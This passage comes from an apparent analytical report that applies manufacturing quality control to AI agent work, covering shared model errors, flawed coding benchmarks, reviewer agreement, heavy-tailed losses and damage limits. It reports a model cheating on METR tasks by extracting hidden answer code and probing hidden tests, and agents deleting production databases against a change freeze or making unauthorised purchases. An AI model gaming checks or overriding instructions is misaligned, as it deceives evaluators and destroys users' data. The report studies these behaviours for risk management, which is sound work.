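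This is direct evidence that models and AI judges share errors, but only on multiple-choice questions. A reviewer of agent work may do better because it can run tests and read source documents instead of comparing the work with its own answer. The newest models in the study date from 2024, so its percentages can't be relied on as estimates for late-2026 models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher figure for forecasting. Three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and the paper concludes that consulting all three is little better than consulting one.

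That conclusion does not follow from the figure, because the paper's error measure itself creates correlation. The paper subtracts the outcome, 1 or 0, from each forecast. If an event happens, every forecast below 100% has a negative error, and if it does not, every forecast above zero has a positive one. For example, two forecasters who know nothing might choose numbers independently, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half the events happen, the variance of the outcomes is 0.25 and the variance of each forecaster's numbers is 0.04, so the correlation between the two forecasters' errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. Comparing errors separately for events that happened and events that did not would avoid this problem.

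Checks that do not depend on a model's judgement, such as comparing an invoice total with the bank record, are less likely to be wrong in the same way as the agent, but someone still has to design them well. Knight and Leveson describe a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused programs to fail together. They thought people who write tests probably make the same mistakes as people who write programs. An agent that writes both the code and its tests could also make the same mistakes in both.

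### One model across different tasks

The experiments above give several programs or models the same problem. They are direct evidence that different models share errors and that repeated attempts by one model fail in similar ways. They do not show how often a model that fails on one client's contract will also fail on another client's invoice.

Some evidence suggests that misconceptions may carry over between tasks. The circle mistake affected two separate conditions in the missile specification that asked for related calculations. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that the same faults recurred within particular models. For one problem, four models produced 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time, but repeated attempts at one problem don't show whether faults carry over to others.

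In theory, relying on one AI model can make a company's number of defects much less predictable, even when its tasks have nothing in common. Littlewood and Miller show that choosing an input and choosing a program play matching roles in the model of joint failure, so a manager can ask how failure rates vary between AI models instead of how difficulty varies between inputs. Suppose a company must choose between two models, one of which fails on 1% of its tasks and the other on 5%, without knowing which is which. If it uses a single model for all 1,000 tasks a week, it will have about 10 defects or about 50. If it splits the tasks evenly, it will have about 30, which is also the expected number with a single model.

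A researcher could measure errors shared across tasks by giving an agent pairs of tasks that look different but need the same skill, such as converting time zones in a travel booking and in a legal deadline. If failure on one makes failure on the other more likely, even after allowing for how hard each task is for other models, the agent probably has a misconception that affects both. The result would help a manager choose a sample, because a sample with correlated errors provides fewer independent checks than it has tasks.

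### Repairing a shared defect everywhere

One advantage of shared defects is that a single repair may remove them all. Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 weekly tasks are defective. A manager who checks 50 of the tasks at random will probably find at least one defect. If all 50 defects come from misreading the same date format, adding a line to the agent's instructions might prevent them every week. If they have 50 unrelated causes, the manager can correct only the two or three that the check is likely to find.

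This favours built-in quality over voting. In the missile experiment, voting removed isolated mistakes and left the shared ones. A note explaining the smallest enclosing circle, or an acceptance test with three points almost in a line, would probably have prevented or caught most of the mistakes that voting missed. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers do not rely on duplicate parts to protect against design faults, but look for ways all the parts could fail together and change the design. They give the example of an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system.

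The advantage depends on finding the defect, and until then the agent repeats it on every task where it applies. Agreement between agents can delay the discovery by making a wrong answer look well supported. A company that uses somebody else's model can usually change only the model's instructions, tools and checks. It needs to test the repair on new tasks, since an instruction that fixes one date format may cause the agent to misread another.

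## Human judgement and benchmark audits: defects that depend on intent

In the missile experiments, researchers used a trusted reference program to determine which results were wrong. Most agent work has no such reference. For example, whether a contract summary is defective depends on what the user wanted it for, and the user may not have said.

### Stated and implied needs

In *Quality Is Free* (1979), the quality manager Philip Crosby defined quality as conformance to requirements. The engineer Joseph Juran preferred "fitness for use". An oversized shaft that still runs well in the customer's motor fails Crosby's definition but meets Juran's.

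In 1984 David Garvin of Harvard Business School sorted definitions of quality into five groups. He placed Crosby's among the manufacturing-based definitions and Juran's among the user-based ones. One difficulty he saw with user-based definitions is that customers want different things, so a manufacturer has to combine their preferences into one product. An agent can write a different summary for each user, but it first has to find out what each user wants.

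The 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the international standard for quality vocabulary, defines quality as the degree to which an object's inherent characteristics fulfil requirements. It defines a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory". A need is generally implied if it is custom or common practice to assume it. Quality theory therefore included unstated needs long before anyone applied it to AI agents.

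A factory can usually settle unstated needs once per design. Suppose the motor maker never mentions rust, but its shafts spend weeks in a damp warehouse. After the first complaint, an engineer adds a coating to the drawing, and every later shaft has it. An agent may face new unstated needs with each request. A lawyer renegotiating a contract wants its summary to cover the termination clauses, while an accountant wants the payment dates. Some needs recur, such as a firm's house style or its rules on personal data, and a manager can write those into the agent's standing instructions.

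### Patches that pass the tests

Software projects often use automated tests to check whether code does certain specified things, and maintainers, the people in charge of the project, decide whether to merge it. In March the US nonprofit METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, compared these two checks on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the agent gets a bug report and the code from before the fix. It succeeds if its patch (its proposed change) passes tests it has not seen.

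METR paid four active maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's problems. Five models wrote the patches, and the newest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch, though they may sometimes have guessed.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches written by people that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of problems, its adjusted score is 50%. Adjusted scores averaged about 24 percentage points below the scores from automated tests. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half the patches that passed the tests.

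Maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the reported bug or broke other code, and others because the code was verbose or did not follow the project's standards. They accepted only slightly more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus's rejected patches failed only on code quality. A project could write down many of those standards, and METR thinks better prompting might solve much of the problem.

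The size of the gap is uncertain. With 47 human patches, the 68% baseline has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which METR's confidence intervals don't include. A baseline one standard error higher or lower would change the 50% in the example to about 45% or 56%. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the difference could come from the project or from the reviewer. Agents had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

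A smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), estimated how much work it takes to repair such patches. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 patches and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and one did not complete its task. The reviewers roughly estimated that each passing patch would take 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the average time people took on the original tasks. At $60 an hour, each repair would cost $26, so the running example's assumption that repairs are free would be unrealistic here.

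Hiding the author's identity matters because reviewers may judge AI work differently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept human and AI changes that had passed the same automated checks. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI change lower and 21 rated it higher. This gap probably overstates the effect of authorship, since the question about AI always came second and mentioned additional human explanation. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers closed most suspected AI contributions without comment or review. A rejection in an open-source project is therefore weak evidence that the work was defective.

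### Tests that reject good work

Automated tests can also fail work that does everything requested. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of such errors. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Because of another audit, Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks.

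| Benchmark | Tasks audited | How auditors chose them | Tasks found flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs | 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 | An automated filter flagged them as possibly broken | 200 by AI agents and a researcher, 249 by engineers |
| τ-bench airline | All 50 | No selection | 24 |

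In SWE-bench Verified, the most common flaw was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In one problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". That name isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests check for work the agent wasn't asked to do. In one case, the original programmer fixed three bugs at once and the tests cover all three, but the agent sees a description of only one.

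OpenAI chose to audit problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500, and the unaudited problems may include more. Even 16% is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had estimated. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500, so many flaws survived a careful inspection.

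METR found fewer wrongly rejected patches. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, across 27 problems, and found valid patches on only one problem. METR did not choose these patches at random, and even in a random sample, one error in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. The two findings also measure different things, since a test that could reject a correct patch wrongly rejects nothing if the agent's patch is incorrect anyway.

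A flawed test can also make a pass misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after its second audit, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete fixes. The best reported score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of the 80.3% must have come from broken ones.

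False rejections are especially troublesome when defects are rare. Suppose a test catches all 29 defects in the agent's 1,000 weekly tasks but also rejects 5% of the sound ones. It rejects about 78 tasks, 49 of them sound. A manager who counts every rejection as a defect would estimate a defect rate of 7.8% instead of 2.9%, and might spend most of the repair budget on sound work.

### Scoring GPT-5.6 Sol

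An agent's score may depend on what counts as a defect, even when everyone can see what the agent did. In June, METR (2026) reported on tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using METR's own software tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

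| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

All three estimates use the same runs, but the highest is about 24 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating runs removed all data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

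A shaft of the right diameter is within tolerance no matter how the lathe made it. An agent's result can be correct and still count as a defect because of the method the agent used, so the manager has to decide which methods are acceptable before counting defects. METR notes that the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### What agents do when a request omits something

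An agent that notices a gap in a request can ask the user, guess or stop. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle such gaps by removing one or two details from tasks in three existing benchmarks. On 100 altered tasks from MCP-Atlas, which tests how agents use software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% at least once in three attempts, compared with 100% of the originals. When it could ask a simulated user questions, it solved 78% of the altered tasks.

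These figures do not show how often ordinary requests go wrong. Pu and colleagues chose original tasks that the reference models had already solved, and on half of the 100 altered tasks, every trial run had failed without the missing detail. The simulated user also had the complete instructions, whereas a real user may not know the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) therefore separates whether a question would help with the task from whether a typical user could answer it.

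Models differed greatly in how often they asked questions and how much they gained from asking. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs and Sonnet in 73%. On altered tasks from SWE-bench Pro, Sonnet asked in 11% of runs and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and gained 22 points. Vague wording could be worse than a missing detail, because agents often assumed confidently that they knew which file "the file" meant, whereas a missing detail might prompt them to ask.

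Pu and colleagues also changed what they told Sonnet about the user. When told that the user was very busy, Sonnet asked 124 questions in 300 runs, and its average progress through the tasks rose by 16.7 points. When told that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions, and its progress rose by 25.6 points. The extra 142 questions added 8.9 points, less than half as much per question as the first 124.

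Deming's cost rule also applies to whether an agent should ask the user a question. If a question takes $2 of the user's time and always prevents a misreading that would cost $100, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a misreading is above 2%. The agent has to estimate that chance, which is difficult.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated requests with an unclear goal from those with unclear context or constraints. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks and ran each version three times on every combination of five models and four scaffolds, for 20,160 runs in total. They checked separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it obeyed the original constraints, including any the researchers had removed from the request. The table leaves out the three versions in which the information was merely ambiguous.

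| Information missing | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Did both (estimate if questions had been answered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which data source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent that does not know the goal usually fails to finish, which is easy to notice. If it knows the goal but not the constraints, it finishes as often as usual but nearly always breaks a rule. A reviewer who looks only at the finished work might approve it without learning that the agent had opened a protected file.

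The 4.7% overstates how often this would happen in an office because the researchers deliberately supplied tools that broke the rules. An agent also can't obey a rule it hasn't been told and can't infer, but some of these rules may have been implied needs in the ISO sense, since most employees would know not to open a colleague's credentials without permission.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by assigning each run in which an agent asked a question that agent's average result on the complete version. This assumes that the user would have supplied everything missing. By this estimate, answers would have recovered much of the work when goals were missing but very little when constraints were. Agents given complete instructions succeeded about 76.5% of the time, so the 3.2% estimate for missing constraints implies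 that they asked questions in only about 4% of those runs. They may have asked so rarely because a missing constraint, unlike a missing goal, doesn't hold up the work.

The scaffold also affected how often agents asked. Agents asked in 26.6% of runs with unclear requests under one of the four scaffolds, and in 8.5% to 10.7% under the others. Asking more often is not always better, because an agent that always asked would query every vague instruction but waste the time of every user who had been clear. An agent trained in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and was right about whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear.

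Huang and colleagues advise users to state at the start which actions and data are allowed, because agents seldom ask. A manager can go further by removing the agent's access to protected files. Like a clamp that cannot hold a bar crooked, this restriction works even when the request leaves out the rule.

### When reviewers disagree

Human reviewers also have to guess what the user meant, and they may guess differently. Suppose two reviewers check the same 1,000 tasks. Each rejects 100, and both reject 60 of the same tasks. They agree on 920 tasks overall, but on only 60 (43%) of the 140 that at least one of them rejects.

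Agreement of 92% sounds high because most tasks are easy to accept. If each reviewer had rejected 10% of tasks at random, they would still have agreed on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56,

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

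Both reviewers report a defect rate of 10%, so a control chart would show no change if one replaced the other, even though 40 of every 100 rejected tasks would be different. The rate also doesn't measure how many tasks failed to give users what they wanted. Out of 1,000 tasks, that number could be 60 if only the shared rejections were right, or 140 if every rejection by either reviewer was right.

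Factories check their measuring instruments in a similar way. In a gauge study, several inspectors each measure the same shafts more than once. The spread in one inspector's readings shows how repeatable the measurement is, and differences between inspectors show whether it depends on who takes it. If the shafts' diameters have a standard deviation of 0.005 mm and the measurements add an independent error of 0.001 mm, the readings have a standard deviation of 0.0051 mm, so the measurement error hardly matters. The factory can also measure a steel block of known size to find out which inspector is right.

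A contract summary has no such block. METR's human-written patches are perhaps the closest equivalent, since the projects had already accepted them, yet maintainers rejected 32%. This may be partly because standards had changed or the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks. Most of the rejected patches were probably close to acceptable, since maintainers rated about 85% of all the human patches as at least 80% ready.

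Factories partly handle defects that no gauge can measure, such as scratches in paint, by keeping limit samples. These are parts with the worst finish the customer will accept, and inspectors compare new parts with them. A manager could keep a similar file of agent work that users accepted or rejected, with their reasons. To build it, the manager could pay $500 for a second review of 100 tasks and ask the users about the roughly eight tasks on which the reviewers disagree.

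## Incident records and loss data: how severe the rare failures are

Even if reviewers agree on which tasks are defective, a defect count gives every defect the same weight. An agent that misspells a client's name and one that deletes the client's database have each produced one defect. On the shaft line this hardly matters, because most bad shafts lead to similar repair bills. But when losses range from a few dollars to millions, a manager can infer little about the cost of an agent's failures from its defect rate.

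### A 1% defect rate with unequal losses

Suppose 1% of an agent's tasks are defective, which means about 10 defects in a week of 1,000 tasks. Suppose also that the loss from each defect follows a Pareto distribution, a common model for quantities that are usually small and occasionally enormous. With a minimum loss of $100 and an exponent α of 1.1, both chosen only for illustration, the chance that a loss *L* exceeds *x* dollars is

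P(*L* > *x*) = (100/*x*)^α.

Half of all losses are below $188, but the average loss, 100α/(α − 1), is $1,100. Losses above *x* make up (100/*x*)^(α − 1) of the expected total, which is one half when *x* is 100 × 2¹⁰, or $102,400. Only one defect in 2,048 costs more than this. That is about one task in 200,000, or one such loss every four years. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare, very large losses make up much of the total, as they do here.

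The agent would cause losses averaging $572,000 a year. But in 78% of years, no single loss would exceed $102,400, and total losses in those years would average about $286,000, half the long-run average.

Sampling would not reveal the problem either. A sample of 50 tasks will usually contain no defects, and it has about one chance in 4,000 of including a loss above $102,400. To have a 95% chance of including one, the manager would have to check about 614,000 tasks, which is nearly 12 years of work. At $5 each, the checks would cost about $3.1 million.

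The average of past losses is also misleading because it is usually too low. Half of all sets of 100 losses contain none above about $9,200, and those sets average about $400. If a check costs $5 and the manager uses $400 in Deming's cost rule, the break-even defect rate is 1.25%, so the manager would inspect nothing. With the true average of $1,100, the rate is 0.45%, so the manager should inspect everything.

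These results depend heavily on the exponent, and on whether anything limits the largest losses.

| Distribution of losses | Median | Average | Half the expected loss comes from losses above | Tasks per such loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 1.1 | $188 | $1,100 | $102,400 | about 200,000 |
| Exponent 1.5 | $159 | $300 | $400 | 800 |
| Exponent 2 | $141 | $200 | $200 | 400 |
| Exponent 1.1, losses capped at $10,000 | $188 | $469 | $1,100 | about 1,400 |

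The medians are close together, so a manager who has seen only typical losses could not tell these cases apart. At an exponent of 1 or below, the formula gives an infinite average, which in practice means that the average depends on the largest possible loss. Capping losses makes the exponent matter much less. With a cap of $10,000, the average is $469 at an exponent of 1.1 and $685 at 0.9.

### How much data a loss estimate needs

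The usual estimate of the exponent α from *n* losses is *n*/Σ ln(*L*/100), with a standard error of about α/√*n*. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used 31 public cases to set the dollar scale of its simulated losses, because insurers do not yet have histories of settled claims for AI agents. Even if 31 losses were a random sample from the distribution above, the 95% range for the exponent would run from about 0.7 to 1.5. The average loss could then be anything from $300 to infinity.

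The manager would need about 1,900 losses, or more than three and a half years of defects, to narrow the range to 0.05 either side of 1.1. Even then, the average loss could be anywhere from about $770 to $2,100.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says that cyber insurers have had similar difficulties for decades. It cites the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024, which cost the United States an estimated tens of billions of dollars. No AI agent caused that outage, so it is only an analogy for agent losses, but it shows how much damage a single software fault can do when many companies depend on the same supplier.

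### Fewer incidents per use, possibly larger losses

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and many of the co-authors work for insurers or brokers such as QBE and Aon. Their firms could profit from the insurance the report recommends. Staff of Anthropic and OpenAI are also listed as authors, though not every listed author necessarily endorses every claim.

The report contains some reassuring evidence that incidents grew more slowly than AI usage from 2023 to 2025. Trout and colleagues wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, so they compared an index of incidents with an index of usage. The incident index averages four series: public reports in the AI Incident Database, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, messages, the volume of text processed, and business spending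 on AI models, which counts double. They set each series to 1 in 2023, or in its first year with data, before averaging. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen by about 80%.

The decline remains under most changes to the data. It is still between 69% and 89% when any one series is removed. The trend reverses in only one combination, where the incident index contains only company disclosures, and those lack much of the data for 2023.

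The size of the fall is much less certain. The incident index mixes actual harm with harm that companies prevented, for example by banning accounts, and with lawsuits that may fail. Companies also find more violations when they spend more looking for them. Press coverage may rise as AI attracts attention and then fall as failures become routine. The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller change. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%.

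Most of the data also concern consumers using chatbots, whereas a manager wants to know about agents at work. Trout and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that the ratio does not measure the level of risk or the distribution of losses. If incidents per use fell by 80% but the average loss per incident rose more than fivefold, the average loss per use would rise.

Trout and colleagues think the largest losses are growing. Their first example is Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund policy in 2022. In 2025 the solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google, alleging that false claims in an AI search feature had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. They also expect that some wrongful-death suits against AI companies could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each. They conclude that agent losses "could become heavy-tailed" if nobody works to control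 the largest ones.

The warning is reasonable, but the examples do not show that the distribution has changed. The largest loss on record tends to grow as incidents accumulate, even if each incident is no more dangerous than before. In the Pareto example, 3.8 times as many losses would typically make the largest one more than three times as big. The examples also compare a settled dispute with lawsuits whose outcomes are unknown, and several involve chatbots or search summaries instead of agents that take actions.

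### Severity in the Princeton tests

In the Princeton reliability study, Rabanser and colleagues tested severity directly. They had a language model read the records of the simulated airline conversations and look for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, failure to verify a customer's identity, and giving in to customers who tried to get round the policy. The model rated each violation's severity as low, medium or high. Most were low or medium, and the most common kind was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke the rules least often.

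This is compatible with heavy-tailed losses. In the Pareto example, 92% of losses are below $1,000, so most defects would look minor there too. The Princeton test is also too small to rule out rare disasters. Even if 130 independent runs had produced no high-severity violation, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%.

The scoring also compresses differences in severity. Rabanser and colleagues give low, medium and high violations weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and multiply the chance of a violation by the average weight. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks gets the same risk score, 0.01, as an agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks. If a low violation costs $100 and a high one $100,000, the first agent's violations cost an average of $4 per task and the second's cost $1,000. Rabanser and colleagues report severity separately because averages can hide rare disasters.

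### What publicised incidents can establish

Some agents have caused serious damage with very few actions. Trout and colleagues recount how a coding agent made by Replit deleted a production database (the live database a business depends on) and created about 4,000 fake records, despite instructions to freeze all changes. Xu and colleagues cite other agents that deleted production databases or wiped a user's home directory in 2025 and 2026, including one that reportedly destroyed a database in nine seconds. Rabanser and colleagues mention a smaller case in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase its user had not authorised.

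These incidents prove that such losses are possible, which is enough reason to protect a database. How often agents cause them is unknown, because nobody has counted the tasks that agents completed without deleting anything. The list of failures is also incomplete, because businesses have reasons to keep their failures quiet and many disputes settle out of court, sometimes years later. Trout and colleagues add that an agent may keep producing plausible but wrong work without anyone noticing.

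The press is also more likely to report large losses. If there were 10,000 minor losses and 10 severe ones, and the press reported one in 1,000 of the minor losses and half of the severe ones, the public list would contain 10 minor losses and five severe ones. A third of the listed losses would be severe, compared with 0.1% of all losses. If the press then covered half as many minor losses, the severe share of the list would rise to half with no change in what agents did.

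This bias can make losses look much more heavy-tailed than they are. If the chance that a Pareto loss becomes public grows in proportion to *x*ᵇ, the public losses follow a Pareto distribution with exponent α − *b*, as long as the chance stays below 1. Suppose the true exponent is 1.5 and a loss four times as large is twice as likely to become public, so that *b* is 0.5. The public losses would then have an exponent of 1, and anyone who fitted a curve to them would conclude that the average loss was infinite when it was $300.

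A company can avoid much of this bias in its own records by logging every task, including those without problems, and recording the cost of each defect it finds. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool such records, and governments to require companies to disclose severe incidents. Even with a complete record of severe incidents, calculating their rate would require a count of tasks.

### One failure at many companies

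Insurers normally manage uncertain losses by covering many customers, whose good and bad years tend to cancel out. This works poorly if one fault can affect every customer. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments. The experiments on shared errors also suggest that copies of a model often fail on the same inputs.

Xu and colleagues give a formula for the risk that remains. If a common failure happens with probability *q*, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

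*q*(1 − *q*)(*M*₁ − *M*₀)²

as the number of customers grows, where *M*₁ is the average loss with the common failure and *M*₀ is the average without it. If *q* is 1% a year, *M*₁ is $50,000 and *M*₀ is $1,000, the standard deviation is about $4,900 per customer. Adding more customers cannot reduce it below that.

Trout and colleagues know of no failure of this kind that has yet caused a major loss. They point out that most software developers keep a second provider's model as a backup, and that providers repair many faults quickly. Insurers currently exclude large outages at model providers and limit payouts to tens of millions of dollars, so customers bear the remaining losses.

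### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Rare failures are hard to find by counting, but a model may come close to failing many times before it does. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by Anthropic staff, uses these near misses to predict how a model will behave on far more requests than the tests cover.

The researchers first measure, for each request, the probability *p* that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour, for example by sending the same request many times and counting how often the behaviour appears. A request that gets a safe answer in one run may still have a *p* of 1%. They then take the 10 requests with the highest probabilities and convert each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). These scores usually lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests it takes to find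 a score that high. The researchers extend the line to the number of requests expected in real use.

Suppose the worst request in 100 has a *p* of 0.1%, and the worst in 1,000 has a *p* of 1%. Then −log *p* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. A straight line on this plot means −log *p* falls by another third with each tenfold increase in requests. The worst request in 10,000 would therefore have a *p* of about 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

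Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of their forecasts for the worst request were that close. Their method, which fits a line to the highest scores, underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They also had some success predicting when models would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

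These forecasts assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, so they share the limitation Deming saw in every test of past output. Each forecast also depends on only 10 requests, which may not be typical of the extremes. Jones and colleagues did not check forecasts for deployments more than 1,000 times larger than the test.

The method would be expensive for agents. Jones and colleagues saved money in most experiments by calculating the probability of one specific piece of text, which takes a single pass through the model. But an agent can delete a database through many sequences of steps, so the manager would have to run each task repeatedly in a safe copy of the agent's environment. At $0.08 a run, the lowest cost in the flight-delay experiment, 1,000 runs of each of 900 tasks would cost $72,000.

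The method also does not estimate losses. If an agent has a one in 100,000 chance per task of deleting a database, and the loss would be $1 million, the expected cost is $10 per task. A recent backup that reduces the loss to $2,000 lowers the expected cost to two cents per task. The manager can create the backup without knowing the probability of deletion.

### Severity classes and failure analysis

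Manufacturers have long classified defects by the harm they might do. Sampling plans often use three classes: critical defects could injure someone, major defects are likely to make the product fail, and minor defects hardly affect its use. Inspectors can apply a stricter plan to the more serious classes. The table gives possible equivalents for an agent.

| Class | On the shaft line | In agent work | Possible response |
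|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A crack that could make the shaft break and injure someone | Deleting the only copy of a client's records | Remove the agent's ability to do it |
| Major | A diameter that makes the motor fail early | Leaving the termination clause out of a contract summary | Check every task, or a large sample |
| Minor | A scratch that nobody will see | Using the wrong date format in an internal note | Check a small sample and correct the instructions |

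On the shaft line, engineers can usually assign a severity class to each type of defect once. The severity of an agent's mistake depends more on where it happens. Deleting a table may be harmless in a test database and disastrous in the live one. A date-format error that is trivial in a note could cause a missed court deadline. The manager therefore has to classify both the agent's mistakes and the files, accounts and systems it can reach.

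Before production starts, engineers also use failure-mode analysis to list the ways each step could go wrong. Traditionally, they score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. This can give the wrong priorities. A deleted database might score 10 × 1 × 2, or 20, while a formatting error scores 2 × 5 × 4, or 40. Dealing with the most severe failures first is safer, whatever their total. The manager can see that an agent which summarises contracts has no need to delete anything, even without an accurate estimate of how likely a deletion is.

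Industries where disasters are very rare cannot rely on sampling to find them. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours.

### Limiting what a failure can damage

Engineers also design machines to limit the damage a failure does. Some lathes have a shear pin, a cheap part that breaks under an overload before the force can wreck the gearbox. The pin makes overloads much less expensive, though no less frequent.

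Restricted permissions can also limit the loss from an agent's mistakes. The manager might let it read client records but not change them, or make payments of up to $1,000 without approval. In the Pareto example, capping each loss at $10,000 reduces the average loss by $631. With 10 defects a week, the cap saves an average of about $6,300 a week, even though the defect rate stays at 1%.

A limit on each action does not limit the total loss. If 1,000 copies of an agent misread the same instruction and each makes a wrong payment of $1,000, the company loses $1 million. The company also needs a limit on the combined payments of all copies, set in the payment system so that the agents cannot exceed it.

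Making actions reversible also limits losses. The system can move a file to a holding area for 30 days instead of deleting it, and hold an email for an hour before sending it. This works only if someone notices the mistake in time. A 30-day holding period doesn't help if nobody questions a wrong figure for three months. Even when someone catches the mistake in time, restoring a database takes the business several hours of work.

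Xu and colleagues estimate loss by scoring each action for how hard it is to undo and multiplying the rest of its risk score by that number, so an action that only reads data scores zero. Zero is too low for some kinds of work, because an agent that can't change anything can still reveal private information or give advice that leads to an expensive decision. The claim against Google, for example, concerns only what its search feature wrote.

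Xu and colleagues also simulated the effect of stopping risky actions for review, using records of 1,000 real coding tasks and assumed losses. Reviewing 18.8% of the tasks reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. A panel of AI reviewers had about the same effect but intervened in 51.3% of tasks. More accurate insurance prices alone did not reduce these losses, since a premium only changes who pays. Experts accepted 295 of 300 loss labels from the study, but Xu and colleagues say this does not confirm the dollar amounts. The experiment therefore shows how a company might compare controls, but the 72% reduction should not be treated as a forecast.

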